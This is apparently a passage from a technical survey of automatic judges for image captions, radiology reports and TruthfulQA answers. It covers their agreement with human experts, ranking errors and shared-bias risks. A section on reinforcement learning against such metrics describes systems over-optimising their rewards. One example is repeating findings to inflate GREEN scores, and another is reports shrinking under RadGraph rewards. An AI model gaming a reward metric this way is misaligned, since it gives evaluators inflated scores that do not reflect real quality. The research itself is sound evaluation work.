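Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote about 1,200 sentences, and the labeller rejected only roughly 24 more of them than people did. But a single rejection fails a whole description, so 21 more descriptions failed. This put Gemini-1.5-Pro just below Qwen2-VL-7B, although people had put it 23 points ahead. The Spearman correlation for this score was still 0.981, because the two systems were next to each other in the ranking. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't rule out a large error in the comparison an evaluator cares about.

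None of these scores penalises a system for leaving things out. mPLUG-Owl3-7B came second on error-free descriptions, ahead of both Gemini models, by writing only two sentences per image. In a study by Onoe and colleagues, people judged GPT-4V's descriptions more accurate but less detailed than those of a fine-tuned PaLI 5B. Which system is better depends on how much the evaluator values accuracy and detail.

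### Systems that resemble the labeller

None of the 14 systems is a version of PaliGemma 2, but three have other links to the labeller:

- PaLI-5B comes from Google and shares training data with the labeller's side of the experiment. Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned it on DOCCI's training descriptions, which also taught the PaliGemma 2 variants how to write the captions the labeller learned from. The version in DOCCI-Critique appears to be this one or a close relative, since its descriptions are similar in length and accuracy to those of the DOCCI-trained PaLI-5B in Steiner and colleagues' tests.
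- Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash also come from Google, which built the Gemma models on research and technology from Gemini.

Gordon and colleagues don't list the systems' image encoders. The labeller uses SigLIP, which is a common choice, so some of the open models may use it too.

They also don't test whether the labeller scores related systems too highly, but a rough check of their published scores shows no sign of this. The labeller's scores for the three Google systems are one or two points too low on correct sentences, much like its score for GPT-4o, and on error-free descriptions it underrated the two Gemini models most. The check is weak, though, because the set contains no system built on PaliGemma 2, where shared errors would be most likely. The labeller's training may have offset some of this risk, since it used mistakes that people had marked in the output of PaliGemma 2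 models.

### When agreement on captions does not give the right ranking

In DOCCI-Critique, judges that differed in sentence-level accuracy produced similar rankings. Judges with similar accuracy can also produce different rankings. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 human judgements about which of two detailed captions was better. The captions described DOCCI images and came from 14 vision-language models and people. The annotators, graduate students in language processing, considered accuracy and how much of the important content a caption covered.

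Cheng and colleagues then replaced the human judgements with automatic ones and ranked the 14 models again. The table shows some of the methods they tried. METEOR compares the words of a caption with those of a human-written reference, allowing for synonyms. VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the caption against the answers. Polos is a metric trained on human ratings of captions, and LLaVA-Critic is a vision-language model trained to evaluate other models.

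| Method | Agreement with people on single comparisons | Spearman correlation of rankings | Pairs of models in the wrong order (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polos | 47.9% | 0.420 | 29 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.890 | 12 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 | 19 |
| Always prefer the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.710 | 19 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 60.9% | 0.903 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.930 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 62.7% | 0.943 | 7 |

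(The last column follows from the Kendall's tau values that Cheng and colleagues report.)

The agreement figures look low partly because ties counted as a third answer. The annotators agreed with one another only 68% of the time on this measure.

METEOR and the length rule agreed with people slightly more often than VDC-Score did, but they ranked the models much less accurately because their errors tend to favour the same models. Longer captions often contain more information, so a rule that picks the longer caption is right fairly often, but its errors all favour models that write at length. METEOR's estimate of how often a model wins was off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

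The results for Polos and LLaVA-Critic give reason for caution about trained labellers. Polos was trained on human ratings, but it is one of the metrics that work better on short captions. LLaVA-Critic ranked no better than LLaVA-OneVision, a general model that was given only a prompt and reached 0.921.

Cheng and colleagues turned their best method into an automatic test, CapArena-Auto. GPT-4o, prompted rather than fine-tuned, compares a new model's captions for 600 images with those of three fixed baseline models, using a human-written description of each image to help it judge. A test costs about $4. The study's human annotators averaged 142 seconds per comparison, so they would need about 71 hours to make the same 1,800 comparisons.

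The reported 94.3% correlation with the human ranking is a Spearman correlation of 0.943 and does not mean that 94.3% of the judgements were right. By Kendall's tau, eight of the 91 pairs of models were in the wrong order. GPT-4o was both a ranked model and a baseline, so some comparisons involved its own captions.

### Scores that change with the judge

More recent evidence also suggests that rankings are steadier than scores. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images. As in *CaptionQA*, a prompted judge answers from the caption alone and can choose "Uncertain". Huang and colleagues rescored the top three models with two other judges.

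| Model | Judge: Qwen3-32B | Judge: Qwen3-8B | Judge: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.7% | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1% | 38.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9% | 38.1% | 73.1% |

The same Gemini-3.1-Pro captions scored 43% with one judge and 78% with another. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how readily each judge chooses "Uncertain", which always counts as wrong, while a guess can be right. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared.

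The order of the three models stayed the same, but this was a fairly easy test. Gemini-3.1-Pro led by about four points or more with every judge. The other two were only half a point apart when Qwen3-8B was the judge, and the fourth-placed model, which was not part of the check, was less than a point behind them in the original results. Three models are too few to show that the full ranking would hold.

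The choice of questions may matter as much as the choice of judge. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, and both were among the models tested. People checked every question for accuracy, but this doesn't remove a bias toward the kinds of detail that the question writers tend to notice. Gemini-3.1-Pro came first, but GPT-5.5 came second to last, so writing questions did not guarantee a good score.

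*CapProbe* also found that almost all the difference between models' scores came from how many questions the judge could answer from their captions, which ranged from 36% to 74%. When the judge gave an answer, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for every model. GPT-4o would rank first on the accuracy of answered questions alone, but it had the lowest overall score.

### Errors that judges miss

Human verdicts on ordinary captions show how often a judge is wrong, but not always which mistakes it overlooks. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, took answers about images that people had reviewed, planted an error in each and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote most of the errors to order, and people confirmed that each one deserved a lower score. The errors in answers about images fell into four groups:

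- Visual grounding covers details that are visible in the image. The altered answer might turn a red car blue, put a book on a table instead of under it, or add a statue to a park. This group also includes vaguer wording and missing details, such as "a vehicle" for a Tesla.
- Semantic interpretation covers meaning and context. A kimono becomes a sari, or a thoughtful man becomes a bored one.
- Visual reasoning covers mistakes in logic, numbers or causes, such as a 15% rise that becomes 12%.
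- Long-form generation covers fluent passages that conflict with the image, such as a moonlit ride in a daytime scene.

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as prompted judges. The ranges below cover all four judges and the different prompts.

| Method | Errors detected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time | 52–75% | 25–48% |
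| Score an answer against a correct reference | 78–85% | 15–22% |
| Choose the better of two answers | 77–88% | 12–23% |

Judges that scored one answer at a time had the most trouble with visual grounding and semantic interpretation. When explaining a score, they sometimes mentioned an error in the answer but left the score unchanged. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made comparisons between two answers worse.

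Even the detection rates for single answers may be too high, because they count any change in the score. Khan and colleagues also made harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that should have left the score the same. In the set-up with the fewest missed errors, the judge's score changed for 75% of the planted errors and 74% of the harmless edits. Much of the apparent detection could therefore be sensitivity to wording. An evaluator who plants errors to test a labeller should also include harmless edits.

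These results come from prompted judges and may not apply to a fine-tuned one. VNLI-Critique scores one description at a time, which was the least reliable method here, but it has the advantage of checking each sentence separately. Even if it worked perfectly, it would probably miss some of the planted errors, because it checks whether a sentence is true, and "a woman is in a vehicle" is true of a woman in a Tesla.

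## Radiology reports scored by models trained on radiologists' labels

A radiology report is in effect a long caption in which a radiologist describes what an X-ray shows. Report-generation models try to do the same. Radiologists are best placed to judge the models' reports, but they have little time, so researchers in this field have relied on automatic labellers for years.

Unlike most captioning tasks, radiology also has ready-made references, because hospitals keep the radiologist's original report. The public dataset MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 chest X-rays with reports. An evaluator doesn't need a model to write the references, and the labeller only has to compare two texts. The original reports can still contain mistakes. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists rated the original reports by the same rubric as the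 generated ones, without assuming that the originals were fully correct.

Three labellers have been especially influential. CheXpert follows written rules, CheXbert was trained partly on radiologists' labels, and GREEN was trained on labels from GPT-4.

### CheXpert and CheXbert

For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It searches the summary of each report for 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, such as pneumonia and fractures, plus medical devices and "No Finding". It marks each observation as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it.

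The program first searches for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. Grammar rules then classify each mention, so "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) counts as negative and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. If a report mentions an observation several times, one positive mention is enough for a positive label.

Two radiologists labelled 1,000 other reports and settled their differences by discussion. Against their labels, the program's average F1 was 0.948 for finding mentions, 0.899 for recognising negative ones and 0.770 for recognising uncertain ones. The rules handled hedged language worst, with an F1 of only 0.286 for uncertain mentions of lung opacity.

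In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept the 14 observations but replaced the rules with BERT, a small language model. They first trained it on CheXpert's silver labels for 190,460 reports, then fine-tuned it on the 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. They enlarged the expert set by translating its reports into German and back, which produced new wordings with the same labels. They tested the model on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports labelled by two radiologists.

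| Labeller | F1 |
|---|---|
| CheXpert's rules | 0.743 |
| BERT, radiologists' labels only | 0.705 |
| BERT, CheXpert's labels only | 0.755 |
| BERT, both sets of labels | 0.775 |
| CheXbert (both sets, back-translation and a medical version of BERT) | 0.798 |
| One radiologist, scored against the other | 0.805 |

A large silver set was more useful here than a small gold set, and using both was better still. But the gain from silver labels depended on the starting model. With medical BERT and back-translation, the radiologists' labels alone gave an F1 of 0.770, and adding the silver labels raised it by only 0.028.

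The model trained only on CheXpert's labels did slightly better than CheXpert itself, though the difference was within the margin of error. It recognised misspellings such as "cariomegaly", which matched none of CheXpert's rules. This shows that a model trained on silver labels doesn't have to copy every mistake in them.

CheXbert's average score was within 0.007 of the second radiologist's. Its scores varied a lot by finding, from 0.928 for pneumothorax to 0.664 for lung lesions and 0.534 for less common problems of the lung lining. An evaluator who cares mostly about lung lesions would have much less reliable labels than the average suggests.

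### How the labels become a score

CheXbert labels the generated report and the radiologist's report, and the evaluator scores the generated report by how much their positive labels overlap. In the example below, two systems describe the same X-ray.

| | Radiologist | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Large left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. | Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. | Large left pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. |
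| Pneumothorax | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Pleural effusion | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| F1 | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

(A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. The other 12 labels are blank in all three reports.)

System A gets a perfect score because its labels match the radiologist's exactly, although its report names the wrong lung and makes a large collapse sound small. A doctor who trusted this report could treat the wrong side. System B describes the dangerous finding correctly but adds a small effusion that isn't there. Half of its positive labels are right and it catches the only real finding, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

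More accurate labelling would not fix this, because none of the 14 labels records side or size. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) tested several metrics on 30 sets of reports that three radiologists had ranked. Of the three sets that involved location errors, CheXbert got none right and GREEN got all three.

Evaluators also calculate CheXbert scores in different ways. Some use all 14 observations and others only five, and they average the results differently, according to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* counted uncertain labels as not positive and gave an F1 of 1 to the 12 pairs in which neither report had a positive label. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same rules.

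### GREEN

In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a labeller to count errors instead of comparing fixed labels. They used six public datasets to build 100,000 pairs of reports, each with a reference and a candidate. Some candidates came from a report-generation model. Others were reports on different patients, or altered versions of the reference with sentences removed or findings changed.

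GREEN is a language model with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on lists of errors that GPT-4 made by comparing the reports in each pair. It therefore learned from silver labels, and radiologists only checked the results. GREEN is smaller than GPT-4 and can run on a hospital's own computers, so patient reports don't have to go to an outside company.

GREEN counts six types of error:

- a finding that isn't in the reference
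- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

It explains each error and separates those that could change a patient's care from those that could not. It also counts the findings that match the reference. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

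Suppose GREEN gives system A one match for "no pleural effusion" and two significant errors for the wrong side and size. A then scores 1/3. If B gets one match for the pneumothorax and one significant error for the effusion, it scores 1/2. B now correctly ranks above A.

Baharoon and colleagues later built a labeller in much the same way. They fine-tuned MedGemma, an open medical model, on 140,000 pairs of reports labelled by GPT-5. When the fine-tuned model and a radiologist found the same type of error, they agreed on how serious it was in 74% to 80% of cases, depending on the radiologist. GPT-5.2, used as a prompted judge, agreed in 75% to 82%. The smaller model therefore agreed with radiologists almost as often, but it had no radiologists' labels from which to learn where GPT-5 was wrong.

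### How the metrics compare with radiologists

The main test of these metrics uses error counts by six radiologists. For *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) chose four candidate reports for each of 50 cases from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists compared every candidate with the original report and counted significant and insignificant errors of the six types that GREEN later adopted.

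Yu and colleagues took the candidate reports from other patients instead of using report-generation models. For each case and each of four metrics, they picked the report that scored highest. This produced fairly good reports whose errors the metric had not penalised enough. The test may therefore not represent the mistakes of current models, or reports that are far from the reference.

According to *Faithful AI in Medicine*, another review, the study found that two common metrics, the overlap of CheXpert-style labels and BLEU (which counts shared word sequences), matched the radiologists poorly. RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms in two reports and the relations between those terms, was more reliable. Yu and colleagues combined several metrics into a new one, RadCliQ, to match the radiologists more closely.

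Later teams reused the error counts to test newer metrics. The table gives Kendall's tau without the minus signs. The correlations are negative because good reports have high scores and few errors. The first column comes from Ostmeier and colleagues and covers all 200 candidates and all errors. The second comes from Baharoon and colleagues, who counted only significant errors and analysed the four groups of 50 candidates separately.

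| Metric | All errors | Significant errors, range over four groups |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.13–0.52 |
| CheXbert | – | 0.18–0.46 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.41–0.64 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.12–0.35 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 | 0.62–0.70 |
| GREEN error count | 0.79 | 0.71–0.80 |
| CRIMSON score | – | 0.61–0.71 |
| CRIMSON errors, weighted by severity | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | – |

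CheXbert labels reports almost as consistently as a radiologist, but its scores correlate poorly with radiologists' error counts. Its labels, though mostly right, cover too little of what makes a report good or bad.

RadCliQ's results differ so much between the two columns that the choice of errors and groups may not fully explain the difference. The two teams may also have computed the metric differently. GREEN's results are more stable. Its plain error count does better than its score, partly because it is being compared with the radiologists' own error counts.

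GREEN's error count also seems to agree with the radiologists' counts almost as well as the radiologists agree with one another (0.79 compared with 0.81). But Ostmeier and colleagues also report that agreement between radiologists on the same reports ranges from 0.48 to 0.64. The 0.81 figure probably compares each radiologist with the whole group, whose combined count varies less than one person's.

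Differences in the error counts are easier to interpret. On average, two radiologists' counts differed by 0.83 significant errors per report, and GREEN's count differed from a radiologist's by 1.02. The least typical of the six radiologists differed from the other five by 1.04, about as much as GREEN did.

When two radiologists chose the better of two generated reports, GREEN scored the same one higher 62% of the time. The 95% interval ran from 49% to 75%, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The radiologists could see the X-ray, while GREEN was given only the original report.

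### Newer metrics and current practice

More recent metrics mostly use prompted language models. CRIMSON prompts GPT-5.2 with the patient's age and the reason for the scan, and gives more weight to dangerous errors. It passed all 30 of Baharoon and colleagues' ordering tests, compared with ten for GREEN and eight for CheXbert. But the team designed those tests around the same principles as the metric, which made a perfect score easier for CRIMSON.

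*RadRef* (2026), by another team, found a smaller gap between CRIMSON and GREEN. CRIMSON agreed with radiologists' rankings on 76.9% of report pairs without ties, and GREEN on 73.9%. RadRef, which needs no reference report, reached 73.1%. GREEN is still competitive more than two years after its release, at least on chest X-rays.

GREEN is less accurate on other types of scan. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each, its count was off by 5.3 on average. Further training on other types of scan reduced this to 3.1, which is still about a third of the number of errors in each pair.

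In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built a metric that can handle CT as well as X-rays. It prompts Gemma 4 31B, an open model, to extract the findings from the two reports being compared, match them and grade the differences. On four sets of radiologists' judgements, the metric agreed with the radiologists more closely than earlier published metrics did. Each error can be traced to a particular finding, so radiologists could check the decisions one by one. In 60 cases, they confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors.

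The same project shows why a model's judgments of clinical significance need checking. A language model planted errors in CT reports that were all supposed to be clinically significant. Radiologists who read the reports without knowing what had been planted rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Some of those errors may not have been planted, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model overestimated how much its changes mattered.

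Corbière and colleagues also compared 13 CT models with a template that describes a normal scan whatever the image shows. Most of the models made more significant errors than the template. An F1 based on abnormal findings would hide this. The template reports no abnormalities, so it would score zero, and a model with one correct finding would beat it even if it also reported many false ones.

Even so, most studies still measure clinical accuracy with one of the older labellers, CheXpert or CheXbert, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. Many evaluators now report old and new metrics together. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, from November 2026, used 14 measures, including CheXbert, RadCliQ and GREEN, alongside ratings from two radiologists.

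*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's data, so the team built another labeller from a DeepSeek model. The system being scored also came from the DeepSeek family, which raises the risk that the two share errors. The team reduced that risk by also reporting CheXbert scores and asking five radiologists to assess 300 cases.

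### Training a system against its labeller

Developers also use these metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. The system writes several reports for an X-ray, the metric scores them, and training makes higher-scoring reports more likely. If the same metric is later used to evaluate the system, the result will reflect whatever the system has learned about how to score well on it. This is a form of circularity, even if the system and the labeller share no training data or base model.

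CheXbert would give system A's report in the earlier example the highest possible reward. Training would not correct the side or the size, and it could even reward a system for leaving them out. The labeller's error rates can get worse even if the labeller stays the same, because training changes the system's answers.

For example, the lenient labeller in the first section gave a system with a gold score of 60% a silver score of 64%. Out of 100 reports by such a system, the labeller would accept 10 of the 40 wrong ones. If training teaches the system to make mistakes that the labeller misses, the labeller might accept 24 of the 40. The silver score would then rise to 78% while the gold score stayed at 60%. An audit sample from before the training would not reveal this.

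When training continues past the point where expert scores stop rising, researchers call it over-optimisation. Several radiology projects have seen signs of it:

- In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on RadGraph F1 improved that metric and no other, and the reports became very short.
- With GREEN as the judge in *CheXalign* (2024), higher scores went with longer reports for one of the two models. Corbière and colleagues put the increase at up to 2.5 times and attribute most of it to repetition.
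- In *EditGRPO* (2025), training on RadGraph and another metric cut the CheXbert score from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding CheXbert to the reward raised it to 6.1%, while the other metrics fell slightly.

GREEN's formula may explain why repetition helped. A report with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 3/(3 + 2), or 0.60. If the report states each correct finding twice and GREEN counts the repeats, the score rises to 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, even though the report contains the same errors and no new information.

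These results compare automatic metrics, so they don't show how radiologists would have judged the reports. A higher CheXbert score after training on CheXbert could partly reflect better diagnosis. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, training on RadCliQ improved scores on every metric, perhaps because RadCliQ combines several measures, which are harder to exploit all at once.

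A metric can also stay almost the same while the reports change a great deal. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used a clinical F1 score as both the training reward and a measure of success. Training on F1 alone gave an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU score of 0.046. A second phase that also rewarded BLEU raised BLEU to 0.097, but F1 only to 0.516. The wording was now much closer to that of the radiologists' reports, but F1 could not show whether this made the generated reports better.

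A metric that works well for scoring reports can still work poorly as a training reward. In *REVA-PO* (2026), training on CheXpert F1 repeatedly collapsed early. The score varied widely between reports on the same X-ray, which made the training signal unstable. The team used BLEU instead, even though it is a weaker measure of clinical accuracy. Other teams still use CheXbert but combine it with other rewards. For instance, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) adds RadGraph scores to cover details outside the 14 labels.

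### Collecting new expert labels during training

A mixed reward may be harder to exploit, but it can't detect an error that all its parts miss. Another approach is to consult the experts again as the system changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks outside medicine. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. A copy of each model acted as the labeller and supplied the reward. Stronger Claude models took the place of human experts.

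Ye and Benton first trained the systems on the labeller's scores without updating it. The expert scores rose at first and then fell, usually within a few hundred training steps. Even at its best, this recovered only 8% of the possible improvement for Qwen and 39% for Haiku. (The possible improvement is what a system gained when the expert scored every answer.)

They then tried updating the labeller's instructions:

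1. The expert grades a sample of the system's answers and explains its grades.
2. The explanations go into the labeller's prompt as a scoring guide or as examples.
3. The system trains on the labeller's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new answers.
5. If the expert's scores have not fallen clearly, training continues. If they have, the expert grades new answers and the labeller gets a new prompt.

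Stopping early is important because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. With this method, both systems recovered up to 35% of the possible improvement, using 30 to 50 times fewer expert grades than full expert scoring. For Haiku, this was no better than keeping the original prompt.

Fine-tuning the labeller on the expert's grades worked much better. Ye and Benton updated it at fixed intervals rather than waiting for signs of over-optimisation. Qwen recovered about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert grades, and all of it with a third. Haiku recovered all of it with a tenth.

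The expert's explanations made a large difference. When the labeller learned only from numerical scores, the system over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A radiologist who writes "wrong lung" next to a low score may therefore teach a labeller much more than the score alone would.

A labeller's agreement with the expert at the start of training only roughly predicted later results. Labellers that agreed more usually produced better systems, but agreement fell as training went on. In some cases, the expert's scores dropped even though the labeller still agreed somewhat with the expert.

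These results may be too optimistic for radiology. The same expert trained the labeller and measured the final improvement, so anything it consistently missed would have affected both. Real radiologists also disagree with one another, and their labels cost more. The smallest fine-tuning run started with 3,000 expert grades and added 1,500 at each update. At *ProMedical*'s rate of $4 per physician judgement, the first set and one update would cost $18,000, and written explanations would add to that.

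## TruthfulQA: a fine-tuned language model that scores answers for truth

The method also works without images. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used it in *TruthfulQA* to score answers to general-knowledge questions, and they tested their labeller on answers from model families left out of its training data. The systems they scored are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the tests would suit a labeller built today.

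The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote them to draw out common false beliefs, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A separate score measures whether an answer is informative. The best system in 2021, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt asking for careful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

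### How the labeller learned

Lin and colleagues labelled the answers themselves, without seeing which system had written each one. They gave each answer one of 13 descriptions with fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for a mixture of true and false. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as true. About 80% of answers closely matched a reference answer, which made labelling easier. An outside checker chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions and disagreed with the official label on seven. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these were the checker's mistakes and estimated the real disagreement at 2% to 6% of questions.

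Lin and colleagues made the labeller, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. They trained it on about 22,400 examples, each with a question, an answer and a true-or-false label. About 6,900 of the answers were the benchmark's reference answers. The other 15,500 came from the systems under evaluation and had human labels.

The 19 systems (14 models, plus the largest GPT-3 with five other prompts) each answered 817 questions, giving 15,523 answers. People had therefore already labelled nearly all of them, so GPT-judge saved no work on these systems and was meant for scoring later ones. Lin and colleagues based their main results on the human labels and used GPT-judge alone only in side experiments, such as one with reworded questions.

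GPT-judge probably uses the same input format as a later open replacement for it. The question follows "Q:", the answer follows "A:", and the text ends with "True:", which the model completes with "yes" or "no". GPT-judge's score is the probability it assigns to "yes". The score is 0 if "yes" is not among the most likely next words, as happened for about 40% of the GPT-3 answers in one test. A threshold, presumably 0.5 as for the human scores, then turns the score into a verdict.

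### Leaving out a model family

Lin and colleagues estimated how GPT-judge would handle a new system by training it on three of the four model families and testing it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. They also compared it with three simpler metrics, which measure whether an answer is closer to a true reference answer or a false one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEURT is a trained measure of similar meaning, and GPT-3-Sim is another fine-tuned GPT-3 that predicts whether two answers mean the same thing.

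| Answers from | Always "false" | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-3-Sim | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (9 systems) | 67.2% | 78.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J (4) | 63.0% | 69.3% | 71.9% | 71.2% | 89.2% |
| GPT-2 (2) | 67.6% | 70.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% | 90.5% |
| UnifiedQA (4) | 45.4% | 61.5% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 89.4% |
| A person | 6% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 89.5% |

(Each figure is the share of answers on which the metric and the human label agree, averaged over the systems in the family.)

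GPT-judge led by about 11 points on GPT-3's answers and by 26 on UnifiedQA's. GPT-3-Sim has the same base model but compares answers with references, so GPT-judge's advantage probably came from training on true/false labels.

Lin and colleagues summarise GPT-judge's accuracy as 90% to 96%, which roughly fits the largest model in each family. Across all 19 systems, it ranged from 79.8%, for GPT-3 with a prompt that made it write like a blogger, to 96.2%. GPT-judge was trained on few long answers, and it tended to reject those with qualifications or extra detail. It marked one answer about Loch Ness false, apparently because the answer opened with a joke about the monster before naming the salmon.

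This is a stronger test than holding back random answers. In a random split, the labeller trains on other answers by the same system, and possibly on nearly the same answer from a larger or smaller version of it. It can then do well by recognising a familiar style or mistake, which won't help with a new system. Developers of other fine-tuned judges have often used the easier test. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024), they mostly reported results on data built the same way as the training data.

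But the test doesn't show how GPT-judge would handle a new question. Every question was in the training set, along with its reference answers, because Lin and colleagues wanted a labeller for these 817 questions only. The model families are also not very different from one another. GPT-Neo/J is a variant of GPT-3 trained on other data, so leaving it out still left close relatives in the training set. UnifiedQA, which has a different design and writes very different answers, was the hardest case. And because the same people labelled the training and test answers, the test can't detect mistakes they made consistently.

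The person's answers are the best guide to how GPT-judge would treat a much better system. Since 94% of them were true, a labeller that accepted every answer would have been right 94% of the time, but GPT-judge was right only 89.5% of the time. It mislabelled 10.5% of the answers, and only 6% were false, so at least 4.5% must have been true answers that it rejected. One was a correct explanation of why astronauts on the International Space Station feel weightless although gravity still acts on them.

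### A GPT-3 labeller for GPT-3 systems

GPT-judge is a GPT-3 model, as were nine of the 19 systems. If GPT-judge retained the misconceptions that its base model had learned from the web, it would label them as true in other GPT-3 models' answers and inflate those models' scores. Leaving the GPT-3 answers out of training doesn't remove this risk, because the base model is the same.

Lin and colleagues didn't train a second labeller on a different base model, which would have directly tested whether GPT-judge favours its own family, GPT-3. Their published scores allow a rougher test. GPT-judge's scores averaged 0.3 percentage points above the human scores for the nine GPT-3 systems, and 2.8 points above for UnifiedQA, the family least like GPT-judge. If GPT-judge favoured its own family, it should have overrated the GPT-3 systems more than UnifiedQA. These scores almost certainly come from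 versions trained without the family being scored, since a labeller that had learned the answers would hardly be off by as much as five points. The reference answers may have helped prevent favouritism, since the labeller learned from them which belief was false on every question.

Within each family, GPT-judge ranked the different model sizes in the same order as people did. Across all 19 systems, it put six of the 171 pairs in the wrong order. People gave the highest truth scores to GPT-3 with the careful prompt (58.1%) and the smallest UnifiedQA model (58.0%), but GPT-judge scored the UnifiedQA model six points higher than GPT-3. Only 8% of that UnifiedQA model's answers were both true and informative, so an evaluator who looked at truth alone would have picked a system whose true answers were mostly uninformative.

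The choice of questions pushed GPT-3's scores down. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them. The table shows the average human truth score, from 0 to 1, on the full set and on the 380 untested questions.

| System | All 817 questions | The 380 untested questions |
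|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | 0.330 | 0.378 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.236 | 0.258 |
| GPT-3, largest | 0.209 | 0.284 |
| GPT-J | 0.261 | 0.287 |

The largest GPT-3 was clearly less truthful than GPT-J on the full set but almost level with it on the untested questions, so nearly all of the gap came from the filter. The untested questions weren't neutral either, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what GPT-3 got wrong. Their best-known finding, that larger models repeated more misconceptions, partly holds on the untested questions. The largest GPT-3 still did worse than the smallest, but no longer worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

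More accurate labels can't correct for this, since the filter lowers the gold score as much as the silver one. Lin and colleagues could measure it only because they had recorded which questions they had filtered.

### Replacements for a retired model

GPT-judge became the usual way to score written answers on TruthfulQA, but it ran on OpenAI's servers and became unavailable when OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models. Some researchers switched to a prompted judge. *TruthFlow* (2025), for example, gave GPT-4 the reference answers and had it judge each answer. Others trained an open substitute. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which anyone can download, and published the result as *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*. According to its documentation, it may fail on questions outside the benchmark.

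Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, tested open judges on newer systems. They translated TruthfulQA into four languages and labelled 400 answers in each, from three Llama 3 models and one Gemma 2 model. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels.

| Judge | Training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
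| Llama 2 7B | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All five languages | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

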